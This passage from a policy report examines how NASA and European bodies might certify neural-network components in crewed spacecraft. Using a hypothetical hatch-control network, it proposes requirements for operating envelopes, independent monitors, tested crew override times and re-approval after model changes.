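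A programme could deal with this in the contract by requiring notice of every change to a safety-critical model, access to the test data, and a right for NASA crew to switch off the controller. The right to switch it off needs care because private researchers might be asleep on the other side of the hatch.

### Europe

The European Space Agency has never launched a crew on its own vehicle. Its astronauts fly on other countries' spacecraft, and it does not certify complete crewed systems as NASA does. EASA, whose guidance on neural networks the hatch team used, regulates aviation and has no power to approve a spacecraft.

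European space projects work to ECSS standards, which are not law but bind a supplier when a customer, such as the European Space Agency, lists them in a contract. The customer first deletes or changes requirements that do not suit the project. After that, a supplier that cannot meet a requirement has to ask the customer for relief. The ECSS handbook on machine learning, like all ECSS handbooks, contains advice and no requirements. A supplier can disregard any of this advice that the project has not copied into the contract. For example, a contract could require the supplier to follow the handbook's advice to use a test set only once.

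Europe's most important contribution to crewed flight at present is the service module that supplies Orion with power, propulsion, air and water. Its suppliers answer to the European Space Agency under their contracts. But the module is attached to a capsule with people in it, so NASA counts it as part of the crewed system, and the agreement between the agencies determines how far NASA's rules apply to it. If a European company wanted to use a neural network to control the module's air supply, meeting every applicable ECSS standard would satisfy its customer, but the network would still need approval from NASA's Technical Authorities.

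## Proposals for extending the human-rating requirements

NASA's officials can accept or reject the hatch network, but they have no agreed test for judging it. In 2026 two engineers proposed requirements that might provide such a test, and several organisations have published guidance that could be adapted for a spaceflight standard.

### Sorting AI by how it behaves

Liz Bosch's master's thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Spaceflight Safety-Critical Systems* (2026), starts from SSP 50038, the space station's rules for computer control. Bosch points out that NASA did not design those rules with AI in mind, and that they do not cover probabilistic behaviour, opacity or dependence on training data. The thesis sorts AI by determinism, transparency, data dependence and the predictability of its failures. It maps these traits against SSP 50038, proposes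 requirements that define a safe operating envelope, and applies them to life-support cases.

According to Bosch's abstract, the framework sets conditions and restrictions for each category of AI, but the abstract does not list them. This suggests whether a type of AI is acceptable depends on its use. As an illustration, the table below applies the four traits to versions of the hatch software. The entries are not Bosch's own classification.

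| Version of the hatch software | Deterministic? | Transparent? | Depends on training data? | Predictable failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pressure limit | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Two-neuron network, frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for anyone who reads the weight for cooling |
| Camera network, frozen | Yes | No | Heavily | Poorly |
| Language model reading the sensors | Only with its randomness turned off | No | Heavily | Poorly |
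| Network that keeps learning in flight | Its answers change over time | No | Heavily, including data nobody has reviewed | Poorly |

Determinism separates these versions less than one might expect, because a frozen network repeats its mistakes exactly. Predictability of failure matters most to a certifier but is the hardest trait to judge in advance. The faulty two-neuron network looked predictable until someone asked what it would do in a cooling cabin. A team could therefore put its component in a favourable category by not examining it closely, unless the standard based the category on test results.

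Sorting by traits is still more useful than sorting by technique. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024) classifies the AI techniques used in aviation but, according to SAE, offers no guidance, objectives or safety considerations. The sound and faulty versions of the two-neuron network use the same technique, so knowing the technique would not help anyone choose between them.

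Bosch checked the framework against SSP 50038 and three approaches from other fields: EASA's AI roadmap, UL 4600 and ISO 21448. ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that misreads a shadow. The hatch network has a very similar problem. The comparison can show that the new requirements fill gaps and agree with other standards. Testing whether they separate safe components from unsafe ones would require applying them to components with known faults.

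### Nine areas for any algorithm

Kevin Williams, who lists a NASA affiliation, released the *AI Requirements Framework* on 14 March 2026 under the name Safety Critical Labs. It is not a NASA standard. Williams (2026) names nine areas that existing software standards do not address: data partitioning and classification, bias, test coverage, continuous validation, hallucination prevention, detection of unfamiliar inputs, resistance to adversarial inputs, explainability, and human-AI teaming.

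Most of the hatch network's problems would fall under one of these headings. Missing records of cooling cabins would come under data or unfamiliar inputs, and a crew following bad advice would come under teaming. Hallucination prevention has little relevance to a network that can only answer "close the hatch", "leave it open" or "cannot tell". Williams intends the framework for any algorithm in any safety-critical industry, so it needs a way to decide which areas apply to a given component. None of the headings covers protection outside the AI, such as the light beam, presumably because existing standards already do.

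The public record includes only these headings. Williams has restricted access to the files and has since issued a newer version. Restricting access is reasonable for a draft, but contractors would need to read the requirements to build to them.

### What the organisations offer

NASA's handbook topic on AI assurance is the closest thing the agency has to its own proposal. Besides the safety case, NASA asks projects for documents such as an assessment of whether AI suits the task, an evaluation plan and reports on the origin and quality of the data. It also asks them to measure how well human oversight works, for instance by how often people override the AI. Each project should define its own "probabilistic acceptance thresholds".

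Anderson concludes from her survey that NASA should set the level of assurance for each subsystem according to how critical it is, because respondents tolerated more risk in scientific experiments than in life support or navigation. NASA's software classes already do roughly this, so a finer scale would have to distinguish between uses within Class A.

Carmakers have gone further and published a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies much of it to a learned object detector, whose task is similar to detecting an astronaut in a doorway. Critical Systems Labs, the consultancy that worked with MDA Space on the robotic arm, suggests that other industries could use the specification as an interim measure.

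| Proposal | Measurable threshold? | Names the evidence? | Says who judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | None in the abstract | None in the abstract | Nobody in the abstract |
| Williams | Not public | Not public beyond nine headings | Not public |
| NASA, AI assurance topic | No, each project sets its own | Yes, a list of documents | "The appropriate authority" |
| ECSS handbook | Rules of thumb | Yes, for data, training and testing | The customer, if the contract adopts the advice |
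| EASA guidance | Mostly left to the applicant | Yes, in detailed objectives | EASA, for aviation only |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No general figure | Yes, an assurance argument | Depends on each country's vehicle rules |

No public proposal supplies all three for a crewed spacecraft. The thresholds are missing for a good reason, since the right number depends on the use. The hatch network is allowed to miss 1 leak in 100 only because the team assumed 1 serious leak in 100 missions. A standard could instead specify how to derive the number. In Clause 4.2.2 of the human-rating standard, NASA already does something similar for the whole spacecraft by requiring a probability limit and the degree of certainty to which the programme must meet it. A rule for learned components could require both figures, fixed before testing starts.

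### Four requirements, worded for the hatch

The following wording is invented. It shows what binding requirements might look like and how a reviewer would check them.

**A declared envelope, with detection of leaving it**

> For each learned component that could contribute to a catastrophic event, the programme shall declare an operating envelope in quantities the crewed space system measures. When conditions leave the envelope, the system shall alert the crew and hand the function to a fallback the programme has tested.

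One proposal would extend clause 4.3.6, on detecting and announcing faults, to count operation outside the envelope as a fault even when every part is working. For the hatch, the envelope would cover pressure, cooling rate, the number of working sensors and the modules attached. Reviewers who did not build the detector would test it under conditions outside the envelope, such as with a newly docked module, and confirm that the alarm and the handle take over from the network. They would also set a limit on false warnings. If the limit were one a week, three weeks of cabin recordings without a false warning would support it with 95 per cent confidence.

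A programme would have to define the envelope using "quantities that the crewed space system measures". For the camera network, it could not declare an envelope of "pictures similar to the training pictures", because no instrument measures that similarity. It would have to use conditions such as lighting and smoke, which would leave many unfamiliar pictures undetected.

**An independent monitor**

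> If a wrong output from a learned component could cause a catastrophic event, the crewed space system shall either limit the output so that its worst effect is not catastrophic, or prevent the event by means that share no sensor, power supply or data path with that component and contain no learned component.

Clause 4.3.5 already requires a way to mitigate hazardous software behaviour. The proposed wording would also require the mitigation to work independently of that software. To test this, reviewers would repeat the forced-error trials with the dummy while cutting cables and power supplies one by one. They would also find that the 85 kPa alarm fails if it uses the same pressure sensors as the network. An inexpensive separate gauge would fix this.

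Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, provide the main argument for such a rule. Classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore place as little trust as possible in the learned part and guard it with simpler systems. They accept that some guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. The second half of the wording allows for such cases by letting the camera network hold the hatch open for at most ten seconds.

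**A tested override time**

> Where the programme relies on the crew to correct a learned component, it shall show by timed drills that the crew can complete the correction within half the time available. It shall run these drills with the crew in the least favourable state that it allows.

Clause 4.4.2 requires an override but does not require proof that anyone could use it in time. NASA lists an analysis of crew procedure times against the time to effect among the evidence for certifying crewed software, so this wording would make existing guidance binding. With the small hole, a woken crew has 16 minutes after the alarm and needs 5, which is within the 8-minute limit. With the large hole, the limit would be about 48 seconds and even an alert crew needs a minute and a half, so the programme could not count the crew as a safeguard against fast leaks.

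If drills were scored only as pass or fail, showing that crews fail less than 1 time in 100 would take 299 successful drills, or about 30 months for ten crews that each practise once a month. Timing the drills gives more information. If 30 drills averaged 5 minutes with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the 8-minute limit would be three standard deviations above the average, and only about 1 crew in 740 would exceed it if the times followed a normal distribution. That estimate does not account for crews that sleep through the alarm, so the programme would need separate evidence that the alarm wakes people.

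**Renewed approval after a model change**

> The programme shall treat a learned component's weights and settings as part of the certified design. If these change, or if anything listed in the component's operating envelope changes, the component shall have no authority to act until the Technical Authorities approve updated evidence. The crew may restore an approved version if its operating envelope still matches the spacecraft.

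The human-rating standard has no clause on changes after certification. A requirement covering such changes would extend the programme's duty under NPR 8705.2C to maintain its certificate, and the rule in NPR 7150.2D on acceptance tests for loaded data. An auditor would try to load unapproved weights in a simulator and confirm that the flight computer does not let them control the hatch. The auditor would also compare the checksum aboard with the approved one, and check the list of evidence that each change had made obsolete.

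The main danger of requiring approval for updates is that a slow process would discourage repairs. If every update required 100 days of chamber tests, a programme might warn the crew about a known fault instead of fixing it. The standard should therefore require less evidence for smaller changes, so that replacing a thermometer with an identical one needs little more than a calibration check.

### Whether the present clauses are enough

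Opponents of new requirements have a reasonable case. NASA's definition of critical software covers any component whose behaviour could cause a catastrophe, regardless of how developers produced that behaviour. Under clause 4.1.4, design teams should consider the intent behind each requirement, and a team that did so carefully might well conclude that clause 4.3.5 requires an independent monitor for a neural network. The Technical Authorities could also impose all four requirements above on a single spacecraft without changing any standard.

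Officials left to set their own test may choose it after seeing the result. Suppose the hatch network misses 1 of 299 chamber leaks. A manager could describe this as 99.7 per cent success, above the 99 per cent the team needs. But at 95 per cent confidence, one miss in 299 supports only a miss rate below about 1.6 per cent, which is not enough to establish that the network meets its 1 per cent limit. Officials who had fixed the limit, the confidence level and the number of trials before testing would see this at once, rather than argue about it a month before launch.

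Before they set a price, companies also need to know what evidence they will have to produce. NASA's *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, a presentation from its Langley Research Center, says that the lack of suitable assurance methods makes development uneconomical, delays adoption and can have catastrophic consequences. The presentation concerns aircraft, but a supplier of life-support software faces much the same uncertainty.

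On balance, a few common criteria would be better than leaving each programme to write its own. NASA's present clauses cover the safeguards around a learned component much better than the component itself, and a programme that sets its own test will be tempted to choose one it can pass.

Where NASA puts the new text also matters, because an agency directive prevails over the human-rating standard if the two conflict. A clause in the standard could therefore add a test for neural networks, but exempting them from the traceability rule in NPR 7150.2D would require changing that directive. Both documents are due for revision. NASA wants the next edition of the standard to fit its Moon-to-Mars plans and commercial partnerships, but its stated aims do not include AI.

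### Detailed rules or broad goals

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, argues for precise rules. It points to DO-178, the aviation standard for airborne software, and reports that no commercial airliner crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under it. The paper argues that AI regulation lacks a comparable measuring instrument.

That record is impressive, but it excludes the two 737 MAX crashes. The software that repeatedly pushed down the plane's nose largely did what its requirements specified, so the crashes do not count as software failures, even though the requirements were dangerous. DO-178 prescribes more verification work as the consequences of failure grow, but it sets no failure rate for software. This approach works because engineers can trace code to requirements. The standard is good evidence that detailed rules can succeed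 once an industry understands a technology well, but weaker evidence that anyone could write such rules for neural networks now.

Prescribing a single certification method would be a mistake at present. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, cites a review which found that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, run-time monitoring and limits on the system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives. A rule requiring formal proof would allow the hatch's pressure network and rule out the camera network, regardless of how either performed in tests. Detailed rules also become outdated. NASA's 100 per cent coverage rule is still a strict test of ordinary code but a meaningless one for a neural network.

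Goals such as "the programme shall show that the component is acceptably safe" would go out of date much more slowly, but their value depends on who judges the answer. The Nimrod's flawed safety case satisfied its reviewers. If NASA's staff losses continue, a small, overstretched office will be badly placed to judge an unfamiliar argument. Precise rules protect reviewers as well as crews, because an official can refuse a launch more easily by pointing to a number than by expressing unease.

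The way NASA documents its human-rating clauses offers a workable compromise for AI. The binding text could contain the duty to set a limit, and the handbook could give the current test methods, since NASA can revise a handbook page much more easily than a standard. Clause 4.3.9, on working without Earth, is a single sentence, but its handbook page, *Autonomous Operation*, adds ten tasks for software teams, fourteen for assurance staff and a list of objective evidence. NASA would have to keep the handbook up to date, however. *Autonomous Operation* still prescribes full MC/DC coverage for autonomous control software, without distinguishing learned software from ordinary code.

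### Writing rules now or waiting

A premature standard could lead to deaths by excluding AI systems that would save lives. For example, if an AI assistant raised a patient's chance of surviving from 50 to 70 per cent (invented figures) on the estimated 2.6 per cent of Mars missions where someone might need general anaesthesia, it would prevent about 52 deaths per 10,000 missions. That is about fifty times the number the hatch team allows for missed leaks. But the assistant would fail the independent-monitor requirement above in an emergency that left no time for a second opinion, because no conventional program can judge its diagnosis.

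The wording could allow an exception where the programme shows that the crew is safer with the component than without it. MDA Space's team used this kind of comparison for the robotic arm, and it suits medical advice well, because the alternative is an astronaut with brief medical training. The exception would need a strict burden of proof, because almost every developer believes that its product makes people safer. The comparison must also include the mistakes that crews make because they trust the AI.

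Waiting also has a drawback, because engineers are already using AI. *The Role of AI in JSC Engineering*, by Wang and Delgado, reports that staff at the Johnson Space Center apply it to fault diagnosis, life-support control and navigation. Military Aerospace's *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* reports that NASA has also asked industry for AI that would help Mars crews deal with failures in life support, power and propulsion. ExecutiveGov adds that the agency wants such tools to predict the time to effect and the uncertainty of that prediction. Even if NASA does not soon give a neural network control of an oxygen supply, suppliers will design these systems before they know what a certifier will require, and the first programme to win approval may set the terms for later ones.

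Aviation standards will not fill the gap in time, because the first version of the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard will be too narrow for language models and probably for most medical assistants. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that machine learning needs new standards, regulations and test methods, some common to all industries and some specific to each. Until these exist, it suggests guidance documents, frameworks of essential requirements and regulatory "sandboxes", where developers can try a system under supervision. An uncrewed cargo ship could serve as a sandbox for some spaceflight software.

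NASA could act now without committing to permanent requirements, because it can issue temporary rules, like its interim directive on medical authority. A similar directive could make the envelope, monitor, override and model-change requirements binding on new programmes for a year or two and require publication of how each programme met them. NASA would then have several examples to help it decide which of the four requirements to keep.
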